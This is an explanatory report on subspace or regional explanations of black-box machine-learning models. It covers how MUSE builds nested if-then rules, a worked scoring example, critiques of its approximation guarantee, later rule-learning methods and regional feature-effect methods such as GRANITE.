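# Subspace explanations for expert users of machine-learning models: how they are built, what they reveal and whether experts judge better with them

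## What a subspace explanation is and who needs one

A subspace explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves for one stated group of cases, such as patients over 50 who smoke. It is a tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people. Most tools in the field explain either a single prediction or the whole model, whereas a subspace explanation applies to every case in its group and no others.

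People need subspace explanations for black-box models, whose outputs they can observe but whose inner workings are secret or too complex to read. A neural network with millions of numerical settings is a black box even to the engineers who trained it. A short scoring formula can also be a black box if the company that sells it keeps it private. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* that complexity and commercial secrecy both make it hard for doctors and judges to know when to rely on a model.

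A model receives each case as a list of features, which are measured properties such as age or number of prior arrests. A predicate is a condition on one feature, made up of the feature, an operator and a value, such as "age is at least 50". A few predicates joined by "and" define a region, which is the part of the input space where all of them hold. If every feature is an axis on a graph, the region is a box, which *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library for regional explanations, calls a hyperrectangle. Other methods form regions by grouping similar cases into clusters, which Gkolemis and colleagues consider harder to interpret. A doctor can check whether a patient is over 50 and smokes, but not whether the patient is nearest to the centre of a particular cluster.

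### One prediction, one region, the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as a patient's high risk score. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour overall. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) covers both by defining an explanation as a simple model that closely approximates the black box over some area of the input space. The explanation is global if that area is everything the black box is meant to handle, and local if it is a ball of fixed radius around one case. A subspace explanation fits the same definition but uses an area of a different shape, one that a person can state in words.

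The whole-model view can miss a feature's effects when they differ between groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk that an elderly patient will fall, and one of its features is hours of walking per day. For the half of patients who have a balance disorder, each extra hour of walking raises the predicted risk by two percentage points. For the other half, each extra hour lowers it by two points. Both groups start at 20 percent with no walking, so at three hours the model predicts 26 percent for the first group and 14 percent for the second. The average stays at 20 percent from zero to three hours. A developer who plots the average prediction against walking sees a flat line and wrongly concludes that the model ignores walking.

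The problem is worse when the groups differ in size. If only a fifth of the patients had a balance disorder, the average line would fall by 1.2 points an hour. This would suggest that walking protects patients, but the slope would have the wrong sign for those with the disorder.

When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the dependence is called an interaction. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns of the same cancellation in one of the most common global plots and recommends separate plots for each subgroup. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a toy model containing the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect of x₁ alone is zero when averaged over all cases, but it is 3·x₁ among cases with x₂ = 1 and −3·x₁ among cases with x₂ = −1. They therefore define a regional explanation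 as the result of an existing method for measuring a feature's influence when it uses only cases from inside the region.

For one patient with a balance disorder, a good local explanation would report that walking raised the score, but it would not tell the reader which other patients this is true of. Reading many local explanations does not solve this problem. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model around one case at a time. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) objected in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* that a collection of such fits does not specify which one applies to which part of the input space.

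Another, less obvious problem is that local methods may not be very local. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses only features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and only features 3 and 4 when it is positive. When feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 play no part in the prediction, but Shapley values, the best-known local scores, generally still assign them importance. This happens because a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every possible set of other known features, and some of those sets leave out feature 6. For those sets, the calculation mixes in the formula used when feature 6 is positive. The spurious score is proportional to the probability that feature 6 is positive. A regional explanation restricts the calculation to cases where feature 6 is negative, so that probability and the spurious score both become zero.

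This is a constructed model with independent features, and Amoukou and Brunel use it to motivate their own regional method. But the mathematics does not depend on that method, and it gives reason to doubt that an explanation of one case is automatically the most precise one available.

The number of regions in a subspace explanation affects both how short it is and how well it fits individual cases. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calls the regions cohorts, treats this as a sliding scale. With a single cohort, the explanation is global, so it is short but may be wrong about many of the people in it. If every case has its own cohort, the explanation is local and fits each case closely, but it is far too long to read. An intermediate number of cohorts can keep the explanation readable and still respect the differences between groups. No formula gives that number, and the *CohEx*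 method requires the user to choose roughly how many cohorts to expect.

### How closely an explanation matches the model

Many subspace explanations are surrogates, which are simple models, often a handful of if-then rules, fitted to imitate a black-box model's outputs. Two measures of how well a surrogate does this are fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black-box model, and coverage, the share of cases to which at least one of its rules applies.

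Suppose a developer tests a set of rules on 1,000 patients. At least one rule applies to 950 of them, so coverage is 95 percent. The rules and the model agree on 870, so fidelity is 87 percent. The 50 patients whom no rule covers need an output to count towards fidelity, so Lakkaraju and colleagues assign them a default, the model's most common output among the training cases that no rule covers. Some of the agreement can therefore come from patients for whom the explanation gives no reason.

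Fidelity is also easy to confuse with accuracy. Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate agrees with the model, even when the model is wrong, so a surrogate that perfectly copies a bad model has a fidelity of 100 percent.

### Other uses of the word

In 2017, Lakkaraju and Caruana called the conditions that define a region "neighborhood descriptors". In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues renamed them "subspace descriptors" and introduced the term "subspace explanations" as part of their method's name. Other researchers call much the same idea "regional explanation" or "cohort explanation".

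Researchers who explain anomalies, meaning records that look out of place in a dataset, were already using the word "subspace", for instance in the title of *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (2017). They often mean a subset of the features, as Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides do in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021). One of their test datasets has 100 features, and some of its anomalies stand out on only two of them, so an analyst who looks at those two can see what is odd about the record. From here on, "subspace" means a region, which narrows down the cases rather than the features.

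Research on the internals of neural networks, such as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), uses "subspace" to mean a linear subspace of a network's internal activations, which is a different subject.

### Who the expert users are

An "expert" can be someone who knows the model or someone who knows the field where it is used, such as medicine, and these are rarely the same person. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people around a model by what they know and what they want. They rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field, and doctors and bankers the reverse. Auditors and compliance officers rate in the middle on both. Patients and customers, whom the decisions affect, rate low on both and are not expert users in the sense meant here.

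A developer has to decide what to change. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about twenty data scientists at technology and finance organisations that did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to work out why a model performed badly, and they wanted to find the regions of the input space where performance was below average. They also wanted guidance on which features to add or drop and where to gather more data. These needs closely match what a subspace explanation is meant to provide, though the data scientists did not ask for one by name.

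An auditor decides whether a model may enter or stay in use, and on what conditions. In the financial organisations that Bhatt and colleagues describe, regulation requires an internal audit of every deployed model, and risk and legal teams carry it out. Among other things, they want to know whether small input changes cause unexpectedly large output changes, which can indicate an unstable model.

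Domain specialists, such as doctors, judges and loan officers, have to decide whether to follow a model's output or override it. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), their main concern is whether they can trust the outputs and whether the outputs fit what they know of their field. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the specialist's judgement as the implicit standard for a correct explanation. Checking against a specialist's knowledge is useful but can mislead, since an explanation can match a doctor's intuition and still misdescribe the model, or conflict with that intuition because the model has picked up a real pattern.

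One person can hold more than one of these roles. Dhar and colleagues give the example of a developer who acts as a validator during an audit, and Bhatt and colleagues report that domain specialists are often asked to audit a model's behaviour. The decision a person has to make is a better guide to the explanation they need than their job title. *GFGE* (2026) adds that the same system can raise several questions, and an explanation that answers one may not satisfy a person who is asking another.

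Researchers disagree somewhat about which scope of explanation suits which users. Dhar and colleagues assign global methods to developers and auditors, and local methods to doctors, bankers and the people affected. Their scheme does not include regions. Lakkaraju and colleagues, however, had doctors in mind when they chose if-then rules that decision makers "who are not experts in machine learning" could follow. In their example, a doctor has a model that predicts depression and wants to know how it behaves for patients with different exercise and smoking habits. This question about groups comes before any single case because the answer bears on when to trust the model at all. The argument is good, though it relies on a hypothetical doctor.

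The interviews suggest a different audience. Besides the twenty data scientists, Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations about how explanations were used in practice. The most common users were machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, followed by domain specialists. The study focused on local methods and dates from 2019, so it cannot show who uses regional methods today. It does suggest that engineers may be the first to use a method designed for clinicians.

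### What an expert can learn from regions

An expert who examines a model region by region can learn how its decision rules differ, which features matter in each region, and where the model makes errors. A method that helps with one of these may not help with another.

Differences in decision rules matter most to someone who needs to predict the model's output for a certain type of patient. MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a 2019 method by Lakkaraju and colleagues, expresses these differences as nested if-then rules. A developer needs only a set of cases and the black-box model's output for each one to build the rules.

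Knowing which features matter in which regions of the data is less detailed, but often enough to alert an expert to a problem. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with a small synthetic model that predicts a disease from age and family history. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, but only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with little family history. Neither matters much for older patients, because no small change in either feature would alter the prediction. A ranking for the whole model puts age first and omits these differences between groups. Methods define "matter" differently, which affects what data they need. Amoukou and Brunel measure how much worse predictions become without the feature, which requires the true outcomes. Many other methods measure only how the output changes.

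Finding where the model errs always requires true outcomes, or a person who can judge them. Researchers call a subset of the data examined for this purpose a slice. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to where the errors are. A model that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients may be right about only 30 of the 60 who are over 80 and live alone, which is no better than a coin toss if the outcome is yes or no. Neither fidelity nor coverage would reveal this, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity would reproduce all 30 mistakes without marking them as mistakes.

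## Building nested if-then rules for regions the expert chooses

MUSE takes a table of cases and the label that the black-box model gave each one. A developer, doctor or auditor can also specify features of interest. MUSE then produces a two-level decision set, which is a set of nested if-then rules. The outer conditions define regions, and the inner rules describe how the model labels cases in each region.

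Lakkaraju and colleagues published MUSE in 2019. Most of it, including the rule format, scoring formula and search procedure, comes from an earlier version called BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), which the same four researchers presented in 2017.

The 2017 paper *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* includes a full BETA explanation of a neural network that predicts depression. The explanation has two rules for men under 50. If they have had depression before but have neither insomnia nor melancholy, the network labels them healthy. If they have had depression before and have insomnia, melancholy and tiredness, it labels them depressed. There are two more rules for women of 50 and over, and three in a final block headed "Default". A doctor can read all seven in a minute or two, and may notice that neither rule for men under 50 applies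 to a man who has never had depression.

### How MUSE builds and scores the rules

MUSE starts by collecting candidate conditions, each made of one or more predicates, such as "age is at least 50 and sex is female". It uses Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often in a dataset. Apriori counts how many cases satisfy each predicate, discards the rare predicates, joins the rest into pairs, discards the rare pairs, and continues with larger combinations. Discarding rare combinations early saves work because any larger combination that contains them is at least as rare.

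In the MUSE experiments, a condition became a candidate only if it held for at least 1 percent of cases. In a dataset of 33,000 people, that is 330 people, so a group of 200 could not become a region, however odd the model's predictions for it were.

The next step combines the candidates into rules. Each rule is a triple of a region, an inner condition and a label, so 100 candidate regions, 100 candidate inner conditions and two labels give 20,000 possible rules. An explanation is a small selection of these rules.

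The rules have no order, which makes them easier to read one at a time than the rules in a decision list. A rule in a decision list applies only when none of the rules above it match, so a reader has to keep the earlier ones in mind. With unordered rules, however, a case may match several or none. If it matches several, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the black-box model most often. If it matches none, MUSE uses the default label, which is the model's most common output among training cases that no rule covers.

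To choose between selections, MUSE gives each one a score with five parts:

- coverage, the number of cases to which at least one rule applies
- disagreement, the number of cases in which a rule applies but gives a different label from the black-box model, added up over the rules
- overlap, the number of cases that two rules share, added up over all pairs of rules
- the total number of predicates
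- the number of features that appear both in a region's description and in an inner condition

Coverage raises the score, the other four parts lower it, and each part has its own weight. Disagreement measures fidelity, overlap and coverage measure what Lakkaraju and colleagues call unambiguity, and the last two parts measure how easy the rules are to read.

In the experiments, each explanation was also limited to 20 rules and 5 regions, with at most 7 predicates in each condition. The limit of 7 applies separately to the region and to the inner condition, so a whole rule could contain up to 14.

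### Ten patients scored by hand

Suppose a black-box model has labelled these ten invented patients.

| Patient | Age | Smokes | Insomnia | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 or over | yes | yes | depressed |
| 2 | 50 or over | yes | yes | depressed |
| 3 | 50 or over | yes | no | depressed |
| 4 | 50 or over | no | yes | depressed |
| 5 | 50 or over | no | no | healthy |
| 6 | under 50 | yes | yes | depressed |
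| 7 | under 50 | yes | no | healthy |
| 8 | under 50 | no | yes | healthy |
| 9 | under 50 | no | no | healthy |
| 10 | under 50 | no | no | healthy |

One candidate explanation divides patients into regions by age. For patients aged 50 or over, its rules are "if they smoke, depressed" and "if they have insomnia, depressed". For patients under 50, its only rule is "if they do not smoke, healthy".

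Another candidate defines its regions by smoking status. Among smokers, its rules label people with insomnia as depressed and the rest as healthy. Among non-smokers, they label people aged 50 or over as depressed and the rest as healthy.

The age explanation agrees with the model wherever its rules apply, but they apply to only seven patients; patients 5, 6 and 7 match none of them. Patients 1 and 2 match two rules each, and the formula counts each pair of rules in both orders, so the overlap is 4. The smoking explanation covers every patient exactly once but disagrees with the model on patients 3 and 5.

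| | Age explanation | Smoking explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 7 | 10 |
| Overlap | 4 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 2 |
| Coverage minus overlap minus disagreement | 3 | 8 |
| Fidelity, with the default label | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With equal weights, the smoking explanation scores much higher, although the age explanation matches the model better. The model labels two of the three uncovered patients healthy, so the default label is "healthy", which is correct for those two. The score doesn't count these two matches. It also penalises the age explanation for covering patients 1 and 2 twice, although both rules give them the same, correct label.

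A developer who cares most about fidelity can raise the weight on disagreement. At a weight of 4, the age explanation still scores 3 and the smoking explanation drops to 2.

The MUSE paper defines disagreement inconsistently. Its text uses the label that the whole explanation gives a case, which would include the default, but its formula and proof count disagreements rule by rule, as in the table.

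Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the weights on a held-out 5 percent of the data, starting every weight at 100 and lowering one at a time. They wanted the rules to cover at least 95 percent of those cases, with no more than 5 percent matching several rules, and to give the same label as the model in at least 85 percent.

### The search, and what the expert can choose

There are too many ways to select up to 20 rules from 20,000 triples to check them all, so MUSE uses a local search that Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009) designed in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. The search starts with the single highest-scoring triple. Each step either deletes a rule or adds one and drops up to three others, and it must raise the score by at least a tiny fixed fraction. When no such step remains, the search stores the result, removes those rules from the pool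 and starts again. After four rounds, it keeps the best of the four results.

The printed pseudocode for MUSE leaves out the option of adding a rule without dropping one. The original procedure allows this, which is how a selection grows, but the MUSE and BETA versions require every exchange to drop at least one rule. An implementation that starts with one rule and follows either version literally can never hold more than one. The explanations in both papers have many rules, so the code that produced them must have allowed additions without removals.

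MUSE applies the expert's choice of features before the search begins. If a doctor asks about exercise and smoking, MUSE keeps only the candidate regions that use those two features. When both are yes-or-no features, there are at most eight: four with one predicate and four with two. Inner conditions can still use any feature. In the example above, a doctor who asked about smoking would get the smoking explanation, since the age explanation would no longer be a candidate.

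However, the doctor chooses the features but not the boundaries. Numeric features must be cut into ranges before Apriori can count them, and those cuts determine which regions are possible. An auditor who wants to examine applicants aged 60 to 64 needs a cut at each end of that range.

The penalty on shared features discourages the search from reusing a feature from a region's description in the inner rules, but it doesn't rule this out, although Lakkaraju and colleagues write that it does. The search would still repeat smoking in an inner rule if doing so gained enough coverage. The person who picks the features can also omit one that would make the model look bad, which matters when a company explains its own model to an auditor.

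### Fidelity and length on real data

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on three datasets. The first covers the demographic details and criminal records of about 86,000 defendants in US courts, and whether each got bail. The second covers about 21,000 high school students and whether they graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out. The third covers the medical histories and symptoms of about 33,000 people, some with a diagnosis of depression. The researchers give detailed results for a five-layer neural network trained on the depression data, and say that results were similar for the other datasets and types of model.

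They compared MUSE with two older methods for learning rules, Interpretable Decision Sets and Bayesian Decision Lists. Both normally learn from true outcomes, so the researchers trained them on the network's outputs instead. They also built a version of LIME that fits a small set of rules around each chosen case.

MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80 percent with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to match it. MUSE and its closest competitor, Interpretable Decision Sets, did about equally well on the number of rules, so the advantage of MUSE was its shorter rules. But 10 predicates is still a lot for a busy doctor to hold in mind.

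A fidelity of 80 percent also means that the explanation gives a different label from the network's for about one person in five, or about 6,600 of the 33,000. How good that is depends on how often the network predicts its more common label, which the paper does not report. If the network labelled 75 percent of people healthy, an explanation that always answered "healthy" would have a fidelity of 75 percent. The 2017 paper reports about 85 percent at the same rule length, for what appears to be the same dataset and kind of network. Neither paper explains the difference or describes a separate test set for fidelity.

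The rules covered 95 to 98 percent of cases, with an overlap of 1 to 2 percent. Interpretable Decision Sets did as well on both measures. A decision list automatically has full coverage and no overlap, because its last line applies to all remaining cases.

The test closest to an expert's use of MUSE compared it with older methods on explanations built around chosen features. The older methods cannot accept chosen features as input, so the researchers adapted them by listing every combination of those features' values and learning separate rules for each. Over 100 runs at equal fidelity, MUSE used 22 percent fewer rules than the adapted Interpretable Decision Sets and 38 percent fewer than the adapted Bayesian Decision Lists. Its rules were also 18 and 26 percent shorter, respectively.

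These figures support MUSE's main idea of choosing the regions and the rules inside them together. But a computer picked the features at random in each run, whereas a doctor would pick ones that seem to matter. The adapted methods were also at a disadvantage. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, and these methods need at least one rule for each, even if the model behaves the same way in all eight, whereas MUSE can merge them.

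MUSE also did better than its rivals in small tests with people, who answered questions about the model's behaviour from the printed rules.

### What the guarantee is worth

Lakkaraju and colleagues say their search is guaranteed to find an explanation that scores at least about one fifth as high as the best possible one. This guarantee would be useful to an auditor because finding the best explanation is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

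The guarantee comes from a theorem by Lee and colleagues, which has three conditions. The score must never be negative. It must also be submodular, meaning that adding a rule to a short explanation helps at least as much as adding it to a longer one that contains the short one. Coverage is submodular because a longer explanation leaves fewer uncovered cases for a new rule to pick up. The third condition is that each limit must be a matroid constraint, which is explained below. With k limits, the guaranteed fraction is 1/(k + 2 + 1/k), less a small margin. For three limits this is 3/16, or just under 19 percent.

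By 2019, this was no longer the best guarantee known for such problems, although MUSE describes it that way. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) had already reported a better one, which is 2/9, or 22 percent, for three limits.

The bigger problem is the requirement that the score never be negative. Four of its five parts are penalties, so a bad explanation would naturally score below zero. To prevent this, MUSE subtracts each penalty from a constant large enough to exceed it:

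score = λ₁(P − predicates) + λ₂(O − shared features) + λ₃(O′ − overlap) + λ₄ × coverage + λ₅(F − disagreement)

The λs are the weights, and P, O, O′ and F are the constants. Neither paper examines how the constants affect the guarantee, so the following calculation is original to this report. It assumes 1,000 cases, 100 candidate regions, 100 candidate inner conditions, at most 5 predicates in any candidate, and weights of 1.

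| Constant | Formula in MUSE | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P (predicates) | 2 × 5 × 100 × 100 | 100,000 |
| O (shared features) | 5 × 100 × 100 | 50,000 |
| O′ (overlap) | 1,000 × (100 × 100)² | 100,000,000,000 |
| F (disagreement) | 1,000 × 100 × 100 | 10,000,000 |

The constants add up to 100,010,150,000. An explanation with no rules has no penalties, so it gets this score. Only coverage can raise the score further, by at most 1,000. The empty explanation therefore reaches more than 99.99999 percent of the best possible score, while the guarantee is for 19 percent.

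Every explanation within the limits meets the guarantee, however bad it is, so meeting the guarantee is not evidence that an explanation is good. For example, if 20 rules all applied to all 1,000 cases and were wrong about every one, the penalties would total roughly 400,000 points, a tiny fraction of 100 billion.

Changing the weights does not help much. With a weight of 100 on coverage and 1 on everything else, full coverage adds 100,000 points. Setting the overlap weight to zero removes the largest constant, but the constant of 10 million for disagreement remains, and the empty explanation still passes.

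The theorem may not apply to MUSE anyway, because the limit on the number of regions is not a matroid constraint. A limit is a matroid constraint only if, whenever two permitted sets of rules differ in size, at least one rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller set without breaking the limit. Suppose the limit is one region, the smaller set has one rule for patients aged 50 or over, and the larger set has two rules for patients under 50. Both sets are permitted because each uses one region, but adding either of the two rules to the smaller set would give it a second region and break the limit. The same problem arises with a limit of five regions if the smaller set has five rules in five regions and the larger set has six rules in a sixth region.

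According to the MUSE proof, this condition "can be seen" to hold for all three limits. It does hold for the limits on the number of rules and their width.

The penalty on shared features is also a problem, because MUSE compares each region with the inner conditions of all the rules, including those for other regions. Suppose an explanation has one rule, for patients over 50, whose inner condition is about smoking. Adding a rule for the region "smokers" with a condition about insomnia lowers the score by one point, because smoking now appears in both a region and an inner condition. If the explanation already had a rule for smokers with a condition about tiredness, it would already have lost that point, and adding the insomnia rule would not increase the penalty. A rule can therefore help a longer explanation more than a shorter one, which submodularity forbids. Comparing each region only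 with its own rule's inner condition would solve this.

MUSE's search still moves towards better explanations, because adding the same constant to every score does not change which explanation scores higher. The constants do not make the search stop too early either. In the example above, the smallest improvement it accepts is less than a millionth of a point, and real improvements come in whole points. The fidelity and coverage figures are measurements, so they do not depend on the theorem. But developers and auditors lose the assurance that the search cannot go badly wrong on a new model, and can only check by measuring fidelity and coverage each time.

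### Repairs and replacements

The closest successor to MUSE is a method for recourse, meaning advice on what people could change to get a better decision. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) keeps the outer regions and uses the same kind of score and search, but replaces each label with a suggested change, such as a different job status for applicants who rent their homes.

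Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) implemented this method in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* and found it very slow. The original took 45 minutes on a small credit dataset and more than 18 hours on one with about 7,900 training cases. With some changes, they reached those results within five minutes. These times do not carry over directly to MUSE, which has far fewer candidate rules to search because its rules combine two conditions rather than the three in a recourse rule. But both methods search an enormous pool of candidates, which is what causes the delay.

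Most of their changes shrink the pool of candidates before the search starts. In one test with about 120,000 candidates, scoring all of them took 300 seconds, but those scored in the first 5 seconds were already just as good. They applied the width limit while building the candidates, so the search has one fewer limit to enforce. They replaced MUSE's faulty penalty with a ban on any feature appearing in both the region and the inner condition. They also dropped the repeated rounds and the exchanges of several rules at once, neither of which had improved results much. They considered the formal guarantees "largely a misdirection of efforts", because a theoretical limit on running time is little use when the pool is huge. The calculation above also supports this view.

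The constants can be avoided. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) gives an algorithm for scores that consist of a benefit minus a cost, even when the result is negative. In the simplest case, the algorithm guarantees at least 63 percent of the best solution's benefit, minus that solution's full cost. If the best explanation covered 950 cases at a cost of 100 points, the algorithm would have to find one worth at least about 500. An empty explanation, worth zero, would not meet the guarantee. The cost must be a sum over individual rules, which suits predicates and disagreement but not overlap, since overlap depends on pairs of rules. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) extends such guarantees to any submodular score, including negative ones, so it could in principle handle overlap as well. The strength of the guarantee depends on how quickly the gains from new rules shrink,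 which a developer would have to work out for each dataset.

A simpler score may be better still. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019) explains a black-box model with ordinary if-then rules and scores each explanation by its fidelity minus 0.01 for each rule. An extra rule is worth adding only if it raises fidelity by at least one percentage point, which a developer can understand without any tuning. A score of this kind gives 0.87 to the age explanation for the ten patients and 0.76 to the smoking explanation, so the age explanation, which copies the model better, ranks higher.

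Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, argue against using common combinations of conditions as candidate rules, because these are often already well known and do little to separate one label from another. Their method samples candidates at random, favouring rules with a distinctive mix of labels and little overlap with those already chosen. Its score adds the quality of the rules to a measure of how different they are from one another. Neither part can be negative, so the score needs no added constants, and a guarantee of half the best possible score has some meaning.

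*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent replacement. The method maximises coverage alone, with limits on the number of rules, their width, their minimum accuracy and how much any two may overlap. These limits are easier to set than weights, because a hospital can decide that every rule must be at least 80 percent accurate, but a weight of 60 has no intuitive meaning. The main algorithm repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and discards every candidate that overlaps with it too much.

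On twelve datasets, this algorithm covered 97 percent of test cases on average, and a faster variant covered 91 percent. Interpretable Decision Sets covered only 35 percent, although it started from the same candidate rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues, however, report coverage of 95 percent or more for Interpretable Decision Sets. The difference is probably due to tuning, because they adjusted the method's weights with a coverage target of 95 percent, while Antony and colleagues drew the weights from a wide range. Other methods of this family, including MUSE, may also cover too few cases when run with weights borrowed from elsewhere.

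The guarantees in the new work also have problems. The main algorithm's guarantee is an advance because it concerns coverage itself, but it fails when the overlap limit is strict. Suppose one rule covers 100 cases and ten others cover 99 each, and each of the ten shares 10 cases with the big rule and none with each other. With an overlap limit of 10 percent, the algorithm takes the big rule, rejects the other ten and stops at 100 cases, although the ten together would have covered 990. It achieves about 10 percent of the best coverage, while the theorem guarantees about 37 percent. The experiments used looser limits, of 40 to 80 percent, where this example does not arise.

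The faster variant repeats the mistake in MUSE. Its score includes a constant, the number of cases multiplied by a weight that was at least 1 in the experiments. A single rule that covers one case therefore gets at least half of the best possible score, more than the quarter that the theorem guarantees.

*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes a method for finding exact answers without a list of candidate rules. It starts with a few rules, solves a simplified version of the problem, and uses the solution to work out which missing rule would help most. When no missing rule would help, the method gives a limit on how good any set of rules could be, and the developer can see how far the current set falls short of it. This gap is much more informative than a fixed fraction for all datasets. The method works in full only for small problems, with up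 to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred yes-or-no features. For larger ones, Dash and colleagues stop after a time limit and give up the guarantee.

*Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) finds the smallest set of rules that reproduces every label in the data. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) does this faster by first listing possible rules and then choosing the fewest that cover all the data. No set of rules can match real outcomes perfectly if two identical patients fare differently. But a black-box model normally gives identical patients the same label, so some set of rules can match its outputs perfectly, though it may be far too long to read.

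Even an exact optimum would not make the explanation unique. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) lists many sets of rules that predict reoffending about equally well on a well-known dataset, with accuracy from 0.56 to 0.65, but differ widely in how they treat racial groups. These rules predict outcomes rather than explain another model, but explanations of equal fidelity could differ in the same way, so an auditor shown one set of rules could be seeing only one of several that the data support.

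*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) removes the need for tie-breaking and default labels. Its rules are boxes that cannot overlap, each defined on the features that mattered for the predictions inside it. If a new case falls in no box, the method updates the rules to cover it, which suits a model that stays in use for years.

Apart from the two papers on recourse, the rule-learning methods described here have no outer level of regions for an expert to choose. A developer who wants both that choice and a newer algorithm can split the data by the chosen features and run the algorithm separately in each part. Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted the older methods this way for their comparison. By their figures, Interpretable Decision Sets then produced about 28 percent more rules than MUSE, and Bayesian Decision Lists produced 62 percent more. With two or three features, the extra rules may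 be acceptable if the newer algorithm is faster or easier to tune.

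## Dividing the data where features change their effect

An expert who uses MUSE has to know which features to ask about. A developer who suspects that a model treats some groups differently, but does not know which groups, needs a method that finds the regions. Most such methods search for places where a feature's effect changes, then compute regional effects, meaning each feature's influence on the model's output among the cases in one region.

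Regions also help when two respected measures of a feature's importance give conflicting results for the same model. One may rank a feature second out of ten while the other gives it no importance. Herbinger and colleagues trace these conflicts to feature interactions and correlated features. Their method, GRANITE, divides the data to reduce either cause.

### Why importance methods contradict one another

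When two features act jointly on a prediction, there is no single correct way to credit each of them. A pure effect leaves out the joint part, a full effect credits all of it to each feature, and a Shapley value divides it equally between them. A partial dependence plot shows the pure effect, because it averages predictions over all cases while one feature varies. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the full effect, because it varies one feature for a single case and holds the other features fixed.

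The toy model of Herbinger and colleagues, whose first term appeared earlier, has four features:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is also normal with variance 1, but its mean equals X₃, so the two are correlated. The three kinds of method give X₁ these effects:

| Effect of X₁ | All cases | Cases with X₂ = 1 | Cases with X₂ = −1 |
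|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 3x₁ | −3x₁ |
| Shapley value | 1.5x₁x₂ | 3x₁ | −3x₁ |
| Full | 3x₁x₂ | 3x₁ | −3x₁ |

Over all cases, the full and pure effects differ by 3x₁x₂, and the square of this difference is 9x₁²x₂². Since x₂² is always 1 and x₁² averages 1, the mean squared disagreement is 9. After a split on X₂, the disagreement is zero in both regions.

The same split removes an equal disagreement about X₂, but for a different reason: X₂ no longer varies inside either region, so all three methods give it an effect of zero. X₂ still matters a great deal to the model, but its influence now shows in the boundary between the regions. Anyone who reads only the importance scores inside the regions will miss it.

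When features are correlated, marginal and conditional methods can give different effects even without an interaction. To measure the effect of X₃, a method has to fill in values for the other features. A marginal method draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of X₃. A conditional method draws them from cases with the same value of X₃, where X₄ tends to be close to X₃. The marginal effect of X₃ is x₃, its own term in the formula, while the conditional effect is 3x₃ because it also includes the contribution of X₄.

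X₄ has the same problem in reverse. Its marginal effect is 2x₄, and its conditional effect adds the expected value of X₃ given X₄. At x₄ = 1, the conditional effect is therefore about 2.76, while the marginal effect is 2. After a split on X₃, its value no longer has to be estimated, and both methods show the output rising by 2 for each unit of X₄.

Both answers are valid. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes marginal methods, which include partial dependence plots and the most common form of Shapley values, as "true to the model", and conditional methods as "true to the data". If X₃ were a patient's sex and X₄ a blood measurement that differs between the sexes, a developer checking whether the model uses sex directly would want the marginal effect, while a doctor asking how predictions differ between men and women would want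 the conditional one. However, marginal methods run the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a midsummer temperature in January, and its predictions for these can be arbitrary.

Interactions and correlations can also combine to hide a feature's effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives the example x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the two features average zero and have a correlation of 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the Shapley value of the first feature is exactly zero, but raising x₁ from its average of 0 to 1 lowers this person's prediction by 0.4. The paper proposes reporting every interaction as a separate term. That is exact, but ten features have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples. Dividing the data into regions is meant to keep the description to one feature at a time.

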